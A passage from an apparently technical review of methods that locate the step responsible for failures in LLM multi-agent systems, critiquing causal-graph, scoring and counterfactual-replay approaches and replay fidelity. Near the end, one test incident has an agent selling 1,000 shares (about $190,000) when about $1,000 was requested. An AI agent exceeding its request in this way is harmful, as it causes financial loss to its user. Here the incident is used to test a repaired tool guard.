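Ma and colleagues state a theorem that CDC-MAS recovers the true causal graph as the amount of data grows without limit. But Who&When has only 184 runs. A different team of agents produced each of its CaptainAgent runs, so the third step of one run may have nothing in common with the third step of another. The steps within one log could serve as repeated observations instead, but only if the process that generates them stays the same or the context vector captures how it changes.

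The theorem makes three further assumptions. The causal Markov property means that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us more information about it. Contextual sufficiency presumably means that the context vector captures everything that influences several variables at once. But Ma and colleagues list fluctuations in outside services among these influences, and nobody records those fluctuations. A vector computed from the log can reflect them only if they leave some trace in the log.

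Faithfulness, the remaining assumption, means that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent, so no two effects cancel exactly. Agent systems often violate this by design. For example, an outdated price from the searcher would normally make the answer wrong, but a reliable checker replaces it. Over many runs, an independence test would then find no connection between the searcher's mistakes and the answer.

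A more basic difficulty is that Who&When contains only failed runs. A regression can't estimate what affects an outcome that never varies, and Ma and colleagues don't describe adding successful runs. Selecting only failures can also make independent errors look related. Suppose the two searchers in the delivery example err independently, each with probability 0.3, and either error makes the total wrong. Among the failed runs, the price is wrong every time the delivery charge is right, but only 30% of the time when the delivery charge is wrong. An independence test on these runs would link the two searchers even though they never exchanged a message, and collecting more failures would strengthen the false result.

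### Scores on a small test set

The framework can still be useful if its scores are good, whatever the formulas mean. On Who&When, Ma and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Agent, CaptainAgent runs | Agent, Magentic-One runs | Step, CaptainAgent runs | Step, Magentic-One runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 | 56.8 | 36.2 | 18.2 |
| All at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
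| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

The step-level scores are well above those of the three prompts. The paper states that the framework "consistently outperforms all baselines across all metrics and subsets", but on the CaptainAgent runs the all-at-once prompt identifies the responsible agent more often (54.3% against 48.5%). The best step-level baseline score for Magentic-One, 7.02%, is also lower than the 8.77% that Zhang and colleagues had already reached.

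The bigger problem is the small number of test runs. Ma and colleagues used 80% of Who&When for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which leaves 18 or 19 test runs. If they split the two kinds of run proportionally, about 13 came from CaptainAgent and 6 from Magentic-One. The lead over the step-by-step prompt would then be one or two runs on CaptainAgent and less than one on Magentic-One. They averaged five repetitions and report statistically significant gains, but repeating a method on the same few runs doesn't show much about how it would do on others. They also may not have tested the baselines on the same runs, since several of the baseline figures match those that Zhang and colleagues published for the whole dataset.

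The ablations have the same weakness. On the CaptainAgent runs, removing one component at a time gave:

| Version | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full framework | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Without reversed edges | 40.7 | 28.1 |
| Without Shapley values | 42.1 | 24.5 |
| Without the context vector | 40.7 | 22.3 |
| Without counterfactual reasoning | 45.6 | 30.4 |

Each of these drops amounts to at most two of the 13 test runs. It is also hard to explain why removing the context vector lowered agent-level accuracy by 7.8 points, since the framework uses that vector to search for the step, after it has chosen an agent.

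On TRAIL, a benchmark that labels every error in a run, the framework found 44.6% of the labelled steps in one part and 14.3% in the other. The competing models averaged 24.8% and 10.5%, but these averages give little information about how the framework compares with the best of them.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether their diagnoses help to repair a system, which is closer to what developers want. They gave GPT-4o the diagnosis of each of 50 failed runs, and it revised the faulty instruction, for example by limiting "search for Oscar-winning films" to films of 2023. When they re-ran the system from the repaired step, 37.8% of the runs succeeded, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no repair. All the original runs had failed, so the 15.4% presumably comes from random variation between runs.

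A gain of 22.4 percentage points is substantial, and random repairs did not produce it. But the targeted repairs had both a suggested location and an explanation of the mistake, and GPT-4o might have done as well with a diagnosis from a plain prompt. Without that comparison, we can't attribute the gain to the causal part of the method. At least 31 of the 50 runs must also have come from outside the test set, so unless Ma and colleagues retrained the framework for this experiment, its training data already included the human labels for many of the failures it diagnosed.

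### Graphs drawn by a language model

Independence tests need many comparable observations, but a language model can draw a graph from a single log by reading it. CHIEF, the method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, works this way. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, a critic also audits the graph, and a reader then follows its edges back to the original log entries. Such a graph can be useful as an index to the log even if it is not a correct causal model.

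In *DCFA*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, a model first lists the suspicious steps. It then draws an edge from step $p$ to a later step $q$ if it judges that $q$ would not have happened without $p$ (necessity) and that $p$ was enough to bring about $q$ (sufficiency). The paper writes these tests in Pearl's $do$ notation, but the model judges them from the text, and nobody re-runs the system. Wang and colleagues call the method "causal-inspired" and say they don't claim formal causal inference.

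The two conditions exclude joint causes if applied strictly. The outdated price was necessary for the writer's wrong answer but not sufficient, because the checker could have caught it. The skipped check wasn't sufficient either. The graph would then have no edge from either mistake to the final answer, unless the model applied the conditions loosely.

DCFA next has a model write a corrected version of the whole log. To evaluate step $i$, it joins the corrected entries up to $i$ to the original entries after $i$, and has the model predict the outcome $Y^{(i)}$ of this mixed log. The score compares the predicted outcome with the correct answer $\hat{Y}$:

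$$S(\tau_i) = \cos\bigl(\mathrm{Enc}(Y^{(i)}), \mathrm{Enc}(\hat{Y})\bigr), \qquad \Delta S(\tau_i) = S(\tau_i) - S(\tau_{i-1})$$

$\mathrm{Enc}$ turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how similar the lists are. DCFA follows the graph's edges in both directions from its initial suspect, moving to the neighbour with the largest $\Delta S$ as long as that value is positive. A model then picks the decisive error from the steps visited.

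$\Delta S$ adds corrections in order of time, so it is a marginal contribution in a single order, not a Shapley value. In the price run, a perfect simulation would give the searcher all the credit for the improvement and the checker none. But in the mixed log, the searcher reports the current price while the writer still gives the old one. If the model takes the later entries literally, the answer stays wrong until the writer's entry is corrected, and the writer gets the credit. The similarity score is also unreliable because the encoder can rate two prices as similar when only one is right.

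Across six models, DCFA found 44.79% of the labelled steps in CaptainAgent runs and 20.69% in Magentic-One runs. The best earlier method in the comparison, ECHO, found 32.28% and 16.67%. DCFA uses the correct answer to the user's question, and it's unclear from the paper whether every competing method received it too. On CaptainAgent runs, the first stage, which draws the graph and picks a suspect, beat ECHO by 10.58 points on its own, and the counterfactual search added 1.93. On Magentic-One runs, the first stage was only 0.57 points ahead of ECHO, and the search added 3.45. The search also raises the time per run from about 32 to 300 seconds. Wang and colleagues don't report a test of the first stage without its graph, so the list of suspicious steps may account for much of its lead on CaptainAgent runs.

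The graph varies with the model that builds it. For the Magentic-One runs, the average number of edges ranged from 46 with DeepSeek-R1-32B to 69 with Qwen3-Coder-30B. In one run, the WebSurfer retrieved incomplete information about a programming language at step 8, the Orchestrator accepted it at step 9, and the Assistant invented the missing details at step 12. From the same log, Gemini 2.5 Pro built a graph that led it to blame step 9, while GPT-5 built one that led it to blame step 12. DCFA's later search changed Gemini's answer to step 12. Two graphs can have the same number of edges without having any in common, yet Wang and colleagues treat an edge count near the average as a sign of quality.

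*DeFA*, by Deng, Zheng and colleagues, has the better test of whether a graph helps. Its graph has two kinds of edges. Protocol edges match a request with its result or an instruction with its execution. A model infers the matching rules from the log's format, and ordinary software applies them. Semantic edges record that a later step used something from an earlier one, and include the model's explanation of how. DeFA uses both kinds to pick out suspicious steps and build a second graph of how their errors spread or disappeared. A model then compares these steps and judges which correction was feasible and would have made the run succeed. For long runs, it reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

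With GLM-5.2, DeFA found 52.7% of the labelled steps over all 184 Who&When runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods and 17.9% for the all-at-once prompt. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, it found only 17.2%. Removing parts of the method changed step-level accuracy as follows:

| Version of DeFA | Step accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Full | 52.7 |
| Without the dependency graph | 42.4 |
| Without the error-propagation graph | 40.8 |
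| Without either graph | 36.4 |
| Same candidate steps, without propagation edges | 40.2 |

The last row is the most informative, because the model still chose from the same steps but got about 23 fewer answers right. However, Deng and colleagues removed the written explanations along with the edges. Those explanations contain the model's earlier reasoning about each error, so the loss may have little to do with the edges. Keeping the explanations and shuffling the edges would separate the effect of the edges from that of the explanations.

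Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA's diagnoses outside the benchmark. They used Trace2Skill, a system that writes reusable instructions for agents from past runs, and replaced its own analysis of failures with DeFA's diagnoses. Accuracy on 100 new spreadsheet tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points in four settings. This suggests that DeFA gives useful advice, but advice can improve later runs without identifying the exact step that caused an earlier failure.

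### Ranking causes without a language model

Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, avoids language models during diagnosis altogether. The method links consecutive actions by the same agent, messages sent and received, and data produced and used. It keeps these edges in their original direction and walks backwards from the visible error to collect possible causes, so it needs no inversion. It then gives each candidate $v$ a score

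$$\text{score}(v) = 0.70F_p + 0.20F_s + 0.05F_c + 0.03F_f + 0.02F_e$$

The terms stand for the step's position, its place in the graph, its content, the flow between agents, and stated confidence. On 550 synthetic failures of 8 to 15 actions each, AgentTrace ranked the correct step first 94.9% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 that read the whole log. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per run and GPT-4 took 8.3.

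Position features account for most of the performance, reaching 87.3% on their own, while the structural features, which describe the graph, reached 34.5%. Wang argues that early decisions shape what follows in deployed systems. But the benchmark's design also favours early steps, because 60% of the planted errors are at step 2 or 3.

The published formula also makes the result hard to explain. $F_p$ is a plain average of four features. Two of them are a step's position counted from the start and from the end, which always sum to 1 after rescaling and so add the same amount to every step's score. The other two, distance to the error and depth in the graph, cancel in the same way in a simple chain, so every step in a chain would get the same position score. The software may compute something different, but the printed formula can't account for the 87.3% on chains. AgentTrace has not been tested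 on natural failures such as those in Who&When, so its accuracy may reflect how the scenarios were generated.

### What one log can identify

If a log records everything each agent received, a graph built from it can show which earlier steps could have influenced the answer, without any statistical analysis. A developer can then rule out mistakes that had no path to the answer. In the price run, the graph would show that the outdated price passed from the searcher to the writer.

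The same inference fails if some influences are missing from the log. Agents may share a file or memory that the log omits, or they may share a model. All the agents in Who&When used GPT-4o, so two of them could make the same false claim without either having got it from the other. A graph might show the second agent copying the first, even though correcting the first would not change the second's output.

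Even a complete message log doesn't show what an agent would have done with different messages. Suppose a second searcher had also sent the writer the same outdated price. A graph can include an edge from each searcher to the writer. But if one searcher had found the current price, the writer might have used it, kept the old one, or reported that the sources disagreed. The log contains only the case in which the searchers agreed, so a developer has to change one of the messages and rerun the writer to find out what it would have done.

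## Testing a suspected step by running the system again

To find out what the writer would have done with a different message, a developer can restore the run to the point just before the writer's step, change the message, and let the system continue. Causal Agent Replay, the open-source tool that Shah released in June 2026, does this for any step. It treats the run as a structural causal model in which the language model itself serves as the equation that turns each state into an action. A developer can intervene at a step in five ways, which in the price run could be:

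- drawing the checker's action again from the same model in the same state (resampling)
- forcing a particular action, such as opening the page and reading the date
- replacing a tool result, for instance by giving the searcher an up-to-date page
- editing the history an agent sees, for instance by deleting a claim that the price is current
- switching to a different model from that step onwards

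After any of these changes, the agents choose all their later actions again, so a single rerun shows only one of several possible outcomes. Shah therefore continues the run from that point $K$ times and estimates the probability of failure as the share of reruns that fail. The developer supplies the test for failure. Shah recommends a fixed rule over an LLM judge, because the judge's errors would add noise.

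### Redrawing one action

Resampling changes nothing but the luck of the draw. Causal Agent Replay resamples each step in turn, keeping the earlier actions as recorded and letting everything after the step run again. The recorded price run failed, so the comparison starts from a failure rate of 100%. With a very large number of redraws, the results would be:

| Step redrawn | Later steps that also change | Failure rate | Change |
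|---|---|---|---|
| 1, searcher | checker and writer | 9% | −91 points |
| 2, checker | writer | 30% | −70 points |
| 3, writer | none | 100% | 0 |

Estimates from fewer redraws are rougher, so Shah gives each one a confidence interval. If 3 of 10 redraws of the checker fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 11% to 60%. With 30 failures out of 100, it runs from 22% to 40%.

Redrawing the searcher's step changes the failure rate the most, but partly because the checker then acts again too. Suppose an orchestrator had started the run with a message that only told the searcher to begin. Redrawing that harmless message would also cut the failure rate to 9%, because the searcher and the checker would both act again, so the size of the change can't identify the cause.

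Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step whose confidence interval for the change still excludes zero. In the price run, this is the checker's step, and no redraw after it can correct the answer. The earliest-step rule would pick the searcher there, so a tool built on one rule will look wrong on a benchmark built on the other.

The rule has its own weakness, because its answer can depend on the number of redraws. Suppose the writer notices the outdated price and corrects it in 2% of redraws. With 20 redraws, the interval for the writer would almost certainly include zero, so the rule would pick the checker. With 1,000 redraws, the interval would exclude zero, so the rule would pick the writer, even though redrawing the writer almost never helps.

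A developer can separate each agent's effect without more reruns by subtracting neighbouring rows of the table. Redrawing from step 2 onwards gives a 30% failure rate, and redrawing from step 1 onwards gives 9%, so the searcher's redraw accounts for 21 points. The checker accounts for 70 and the writer for none. An opening message that made no difference would also get zero. Shah also mentions giving later agents the same random numbers in every version of the run, but notes that this is hard once the agents have read different messages. If it worked, redrawing either the searcher or the checker alone would give a failure rate of 30%, and the two would tie.

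Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step model in which the middle step decides the outcome. The method picked the middle step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect. This shows the software works as intended in a simple case, but it doesn't measure accuracy on real failures. The customer-support example also uses mock tools. In a second artificial model, where two steps had to fail together, the separate effects added up to more than the total effect, so Shah also provides a Shapley estimator.

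Testing every step also takes a lot of computation. If the reruns are as long as the original, redrawing each step of an $n$-step run $K$ times takes about $Kn(n+1)/2$ new actions. For 50 steps and 20 redraws per step, that is 25,500 new actions.

A more basic limit is that resampling detects only errors that a step makes on some runs but not others. If the searcher returns the outdated price every time because the old page comes first in the search results, redrawing its action changes nothing. If the checker also skips its check every time, redrawing any step has no effect, and the method finds no cause. Developers most need to fix these failures because they will happen again. The other four interventions can still test them, but someone has to decide what to change.

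*Before the Fall* replays failed runs to look for the earliest point after which the agent keeps failing. The agents used Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models for office tasks such as managing calendars and refunds. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had such a point partway through the run, five counted as failures from the start, and seven gave unstable results. Of 50 failures with subtle planted errors, only seven had such a point partway through. The samples are small, but they suggest that replay will often fail to single out a step.

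### Putting a correct action in its place

When redrawing doesn't help, a developer can replace the suspected action with a better one and see whether the run succeeds. *CausalFlow* does this for every step except the last. An LLM reads the history, the step and a description of the failure, and proposes $K$ small corrections, normally three. The causal responsibility score of step $s_i$ is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \in \{1,\ldots,K\}} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\text{the run succeeds after replacing } s_i \text{ with } s_i'^{(k)}\bigr]$$

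A step scores 1 if at least one correction works, and 0 otherwise. Among the corrections that work, CausalFlow keeps the one closest to the original wording. It compares tokens at the same position in the two texts, so inserting one word at the start can look like a complete rewrite.

*CausalFlow* tested single agents rather than groups, on school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP), difficult web questions (SealQA Hard) and medical questions that require browsing (MedBrowseComp). The agents used GPT-5 Chat on MBPP and Gemini models on the other three.

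| Benchmark | Failures | Repaired | How the outcome was decided | API cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | an LLM's prediction | $31.56 |
| MBPP | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | running the code | $9.72 |
| SealQA Hard | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | an LLM's prediction | $16.36 |
| MedBrowseComp | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | an LLM's prediction | $27.05 |

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failures for about 15 cents each, including the cost of the original runs. But it executed the corrected run only on MBPP. For the other 354 repairs, an LLM predicted the outcome, much as in A2P. According to one appendix, GSM8K runs were executed too, but the main text and two other appendices contradict this. Reviewers checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks and agreed with 91% and 86% of the verdicts they could assess. This agreement supports using the LLM as a grader, but a reviewer reading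 a predicted run can't tell what the search engine would have returned.

The MBPP counts are also inconsistent, since 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the stated total of 947. On GSM8K, the repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, the same score the model gets by answering directly. CausalFlow requires the agent to write its work as labelled steps, and this format had lowered accuracy by 13 points before the repairs.

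The repair prompt also includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp. It rose by six points on MBPP and hardly changed on GSM8K. The SealQA comparison covers only 21 runs, but the drop is what we would expect if some corrections had included the answer. In the price run, for example, writing the current price into the checker's message will fix the answer whether or not the checker could have found that price.

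Counting any success out of several tries also risks giving a step a score of 1 by chance. If a rerun has a 15% chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, three tries at one step would succeed at least once 39% of the time. Fixed Python code gives the same test result every time, so this problem largely doesn't affect the MBPP figure. It would affect a group of agents that draw new actions after the correction.

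*AgenTracer* (2025) uses corrected actions to produce training data. Its pipeline replaces actions in a failed multi-agent run with an oracle's corrections to find the step whose correction makes the run succeed, and labels that step as the decisive error. This method and planted errors together produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six datasets. The developers then trained Qwen3-8B on these failures by reinforcement learning, with rewards for naming the right agent and the right step. The trained model names the agent and step from a log without rerunning the system, so replay is needed only to build the training data.

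Diagnosis then takes little compute, but the trained model is again judging from a log. In *ReCast*'s comparison on Who&When, it did only a little better than the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna with a plain prompt. Any fault in the replays would also carry over into the labels. Who&When Pro objects that regenerated steps in Aegis may drift from the original, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that this objection also applies to AgenTracer.

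### Changing what an agent is told

A developer may not be able to write the correct action, especially if it depends on a web page nobody has opened. It is easier to tell the agent what went wrong and let it act. DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", does this by editing messages.

Its developers first reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One runs in Who&When and considered the human labels uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had started over several times, and in seven, they found no clear error at the labelled step. They also found that adding step numbers and a short version of the annotators' guidance to the all-at-once prompt raised GPT-4o's step-level accuracy on Magentic-One runs from 6% to 24%. That prompt contains no counterfactual reasoning, so the result strengthens the suspicion that much of A2P's gain came from numbering the steps.

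DoVer works in four stages:

1. An LLM splits the log into attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected agent and step, and gives a reason.
3. It turns the reason into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction the orchestrator sends to another agent.
4. Software restores the system to that step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It repeats this three times.

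Stage 4 needs saved states, which Who&When doesn't include, so the researchers ran Magentic-One again on its questions and on 45 other easy GAIA questions. They also built a group of agents for GSMPlus, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o powered both the agents and the edits. The results in *DoVer* were:

| Questions | Failed runs | Edits tested | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
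| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 26 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, other easy questions | 26 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% |

The percentages are shares of reruns, although the paper's introduction presents them as shares of failures. The two can differ because a failed run often had several edits, and one might have worked while the others didn't. DoVer also proposed no edit for 73 of the 214 GSMPlus failures, sometimes because the LLM wrongly concluded there had been no mistake. Testing the 432 edits took 1,296 reruns.

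It is uncertain how much the edits helped, because the main results include no reruns with the original message left in place. In Ma and colleagues' repair test, 15.4% of failed runs succeeded without any repair. Canale and Soulis cite a 6.9% success rate for unguided reruns on another collection of failures. On the Who&When questions, the edits would have added little if the rate for DoVer's runs were near 15%, but would account for more than half of the successes if it were near 7%. *DoVer* compares its method with two others that criticize the final answer and try to improve it. Neither repaired any of the 26 GAIA failures, but both start from the end of the run, so they don't show how often rerunning from the middle without an edit would have succeeded.

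The quality of the edit seems to matter. On the GAIA questions from Who&When, the success rate was 11.3% when Qwen3-8B wrote the edits and 16.9% when the larger Qwen3-32B did. A poor edit can do harm, so 11.3% isn't an estimate of the success rate without an edit.

DoVer also classifies each suspicion. A suspicion is validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents followed the edit in at least two, it is partially validated or refuted, depending on how much progress the agents made. All other suspicions are inconclusive. The 234 edits to Magentic-One runs validated 49 suspicions, partially validated 16, refuted 46 and left 123 inconclusive. Validated and refuted suspicions together make up only 41%, although according to the paper's conclusion DoVer confirms or rules out most suspicions.

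The inconclusive cases helped the researchers find gaps in the agents' tools. In one, DoVer told the WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The WebSurfer had no tool for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down one screen. The researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files. DoVer's edits then solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

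*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of the rerun to revise the diagnosis. The method targets silent failures, in which the agent finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. It picks a suspected step, tests a correction written for that diagnosis, and uses the difference between the failed and successful runs as evidence in its final choice of step. On four benchmarks of multi-step reasoning, it located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same judge model, with the largest gains on structured logs of tool use.

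According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, REFLECT inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation, and its controls include a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. These controls help separate the effect of the repair message's content from the effect of interrupting the agent. If the placebo worked as well as the real message, a second chance alone would explain the success. If the wrong-step repair worked as well, the message might be useful, but its success wouldn't show where the error was. The comparison isn't quite even, because the main reruns use temperature 0, where the model chooses its most probable tokens, while the controls use temperature 0.2, which adds some randomness.

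### Three tests of one skipped check

Another draw, a correct action and a hint can each succeed where the others fail. Suppose we know that the checker skipped its check but not why. The tests would come out differently for different reasons:

| Why the checker skipped the check | Another draw | A completed check in its place | A hint to check the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| It skips checks in 30% of runs | usually helps | helps | probably helps |
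| It takes the check to be optional | rarely helps | helps | probably helps |
| It has no tool for opening the page | can't help | helps | can't help |

A completed check helps in every row, so this test can show only that the skipped check mattered. A developer can use the other two tests to decide what to change. If another draw usually helps, the developer might run the checker twice. If only a hint helps, the instructions probably need rewriting. If neither helps, the checker may lack a tool, as the WebSurfer did.

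A failed hint is harder to interpret than a failed correction, because the agent may have ignored or misunderstood the hint, or the hint's author may have had the wrong explanation. *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well agents reflect on their own failures, found that agents avoided a failure more often when they had detected, located and diagnosed it correctly. Correctly locating the step on its own was associated with avoiding the failure less often. This is only a correlation, and the harder failures may have been easier to locate than to explain. But it suggests that a hint such as "the error is at step 2" could mislead an agent if it comes without the right reason.

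The kind of edit DoVer makes depends on the suspected agent. When that agent is the orchestrator, DoVer replaces the orchestrator's own action. When it is the WebSurfer, DoVer still edits the orchestrator's message, which gives the WebSurfer a hint. A successful rerun then shows that the WebSurfer could do the job with clearer instructions, but not whether the original instructions were at fault or the WebSurfer should have managed with them.

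### Repairs that don't reveal the cause

A successful repair shows that changing a step in a particular way was enough to produce a right answer. It doesn't prove that the original action at that step caused the failure, because the repair may have worked for another reason. In the price run, for example, a repair could change the orchestrator's plan so that the searcher uses a different shop's website, where the price happens to be current. The answer would then be right, even though nothing was wrong with the original plan.

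In long runs, repairs may be possible at many steps. *CausalFlow* suggests that most repaired runs have only one or two responsible steps. But in a test with five proposed corrections per step on 100 failed GSM8K runs, 615 steps, or about six per run, each had at least two corrections that appeared to work. The sample may not be typical, since 96 of the 100 runs had a repair, compared with 52% in the main experiment. Still, marking six steps in a short calculation as responsible does little to show where the error began. A later arithmetic step can often undo an earlier mistake, so changing the later step can work even if it handled the numbers it received correctly.

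*CausalFlow* also reports a precision of 68% to 84% for its responsibility score. Precision here is the share of marked steps that have a successful repair, not the share that caused the failure. It should be 100%, because the score marks a step only when a repair has worked. The lower figures may mean that a second check sometimes disagreed with the first.

The results on MBPP show most clearly that repairing a failure doesn't require finding its cause. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticizes its whole answer and rewrites it, repaired 80% of the failed programs, nearly twice CausalFlow's share. It made larger changes and didn't test which step was responsible, but its result is better for someone who only needs working code. Canale and Soulis also distinguish repairing a failure from finding its cause. Their benchmark rewards an effective intervention whether or not it comes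 at the earliest cause.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a step was not at fault because correcting it didn't help. In the delivery example, correcting only one of the two searchers leaves the total wrong, so CausalFlow would give both searchers a score of 0. DoVer could treat both suspicions as refuted, unless it counted a correct price as progress. Correcting both errors together would reveal them, but a run of 50 steps has 1,225 pairs to try.

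## How far a replayed run can be trusted

A replay is good evidence about the original run only if the system resumes in the state the original had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide that state into the environment, the process state and the history. The environment is whatever the tools can read or change, such as files, databases and web pages. The process state belongs to the running program and includes its open connections and its position in any random number stream. The history is the text the agent sees. An ordinary log records most of the history, but little of the environment or the process state.

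Suppose a developer replays the price run a week later, starting at the checker's step and making the checker look up the date. The log supplies the searcher's message, but the shop may have changed its website since. If the checker now finds the current price, we can't tell whether it would have done so on the day of the failure.

### Exact replay and replay in distribution

A replay is exact if the same actions, with the same random numbers, produce identical results from the restored state. A weaker standard is that the replay matches in distribution, which means that individual continuations may differ, but each outcome is as likely as it would have been if the original system had continued from that state.

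A developer needs exact replay to claim that a particular run would have succeeded with a different action, because Pearl's counterfactual holds the random factors of the original run fixed. Replay that matches only in distribution is enough to claim that a change lowers the failure rate from a given state, provided the developer replays many times both with and without the change.

Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite earlier findings that a model's output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, and can change with the hardware and the number of requests the server processes together. They also repeated a few calls to a hosted model with identical text and the same random seed. The outputs differed in all four pairs of calls they could compare, whereas a model they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs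 is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure whether a replay meets the standard that applies to it and to report the result as a replay certificate. For exact replay, the certificate is the rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run while a fixed script chooses the actions. For a match in distribution, it could be a comparison of success rates, with the largest acceptable difference set in advance. They found no such measurement for DoVer, REFLECT, Who&When Pro or Causal Agent Replay.

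### Identical snapshots, different continuations

Their own test, published in November 2026, shows how a reasonable check can miss a bad restoration. They used AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark whose tools can fail at random at a chosen rate, and saved snapshots at 24 points. No language model took part. A fixed script that knew the right answers made the tool calls and retried any that failed. The restored snapshots were byte-identical to the saved ones. The table gives the number of states, out of 24, in which two continuations differed:

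| Comparison | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a restored snapshot | 9 | 20 |
| Five restored copies of one snapshot | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a snapshot that includes the random stream's position | 0 | 0 |

The tools drew their failures from the process's random stream, and the snapshot didn't record the run's position in it. Each restored copy therefore started again at the beginning of the stream, while the live run was partway through it. The five copies agreed with one another, so a developer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration was perfect.

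Independent draws would have differed in about 11 and 20 of the 24 states, so the restored runs were barely closer to the live run than unrelated runs would have been.

The script kept retrying until its calls succeeded, so the final grade never changed, and comparing only outcomes would also have hidden the problem. An agent that gives up after a failed call might well reach a different outcome, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test one, so we don't know how much this kind of error distorts replays of real agents.

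They also ran a small check on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. All 25 restored copies, from five short scripted tasks, behaved identically. This required clearing database connections that the program kept in memory, because otherwise it ignored the restored files without reporting an error.

### Replaying 71 failures in AppWorld

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined AppWorld more closely in the same month. They took 71 failed runs by a GPT-4o agent and executed the recorded code again without calling a model. In one condition they set the random seed once, at the start. In the other they reset it before every step. They accepted a replay if it matched the original in two separate processes. The number they accepted depended on what had to match:

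| What had to match | Seed set once | Seed reset before every step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

One of the 71 runs did not finish within the time limit. Under the strictest check, resetting the seed made 26 more runs match, but most of these had differed only in their printed text. With the seed set once, 25 replays stopped matching when they printed the expiry details of a login token, a string that proves the user has logged in. All 70 finished runs still reached the recorded database and verdict.

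Ignoring such text is safe when the code is fixed, but a live agent reads it and could act differently as a result. In the remaining four cases the stored data did differ, although the grader's verdict was the same.

Passing every check didn't guarantee an equivalent state either. In one original run, the service issued the same token at every login, but the replay with the seed set once received 20 different tokens. The program printed only the first token, so the output still matched. Liu and Lu then added code that logged out with the latest token and tried to edit a playlist with the first. The service refused the edit in the replay with a single token, because logging out had cancelled that token, but allowed it in the replay with 20. A developer testing a repair on the 20-token replay could therefore see an action succeed that would probably have failed in the original run.

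What the agent does next determines how complete a restoration must be. The token mattered only because the added code logged out and then reused it. Liu and Lu chose this example to explain the mechanism and don't estimate how often such cases arise. They found no differences in 12 runs from another benchmark.

The grader can also interfere with a fidelity check. Saving the database after grading, rather than before, would have cut the accepted replays from 42 to 35 in one condition and from 68 to 58 in the other. In the affected runs, the grader had redirected the program to a different database, so the export read from that one, although the agent's own data were intact.

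### Tools that change something outside the log

A replay that repeats the agent's tool calls also repeats their effects. In Shah's customer-support example, it could refund the customer a second time. One way to avoid this is to return the recorded results instead of calling the tools. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) does this for model calls, tool calls and decisions about which step comes next, and lets the developer choose which steps run live. The method is faithful as long as a step's output depends only on its recorded input, which isn't true of a step that reads a clock or a database.

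Replaying a recorded result does not recreate the action's effect, though. Suppose the agent issued a refund at step 3 and we replay from step 5. The agent reads in the record that the refund succeeded, but the test database contains no refund. If the agent looks up the order, it will see that the customer hasn't been refunded and may issue the refund again, a failure that couldn't have happened in the original run.

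Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, give three situations in which this problem doesn't arise:

- The earlier steps wrote nothing that the later ones need.
- The developer can reset the environment and safely perform the write again.
- A checkpoint of the service itself brings the written data back.

Their experiments kept all the failed runs, including any that met none of these conditions, so some of their replays may have resumed in a state that didn't match the agent's history.

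For a tool that deletes files or moves money, Chawla and Koul recommend live execution only in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm. In one of their six test incidents, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when the request was for about $1,000. Chronicle replays the model's recorded order and runs a repaired version of the trading tool to check whether a new limit blocks the sale. In all six incidents, the test failed with the old tool and passed with the repaired one. Replaying the tool's recorded result as well would not have tested the repair, because the new code would never have run. The models in these tests were simulated, so the results show that the software works but not how faithfully it would replay a real agent.

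### Repairing a failure or getting lucky

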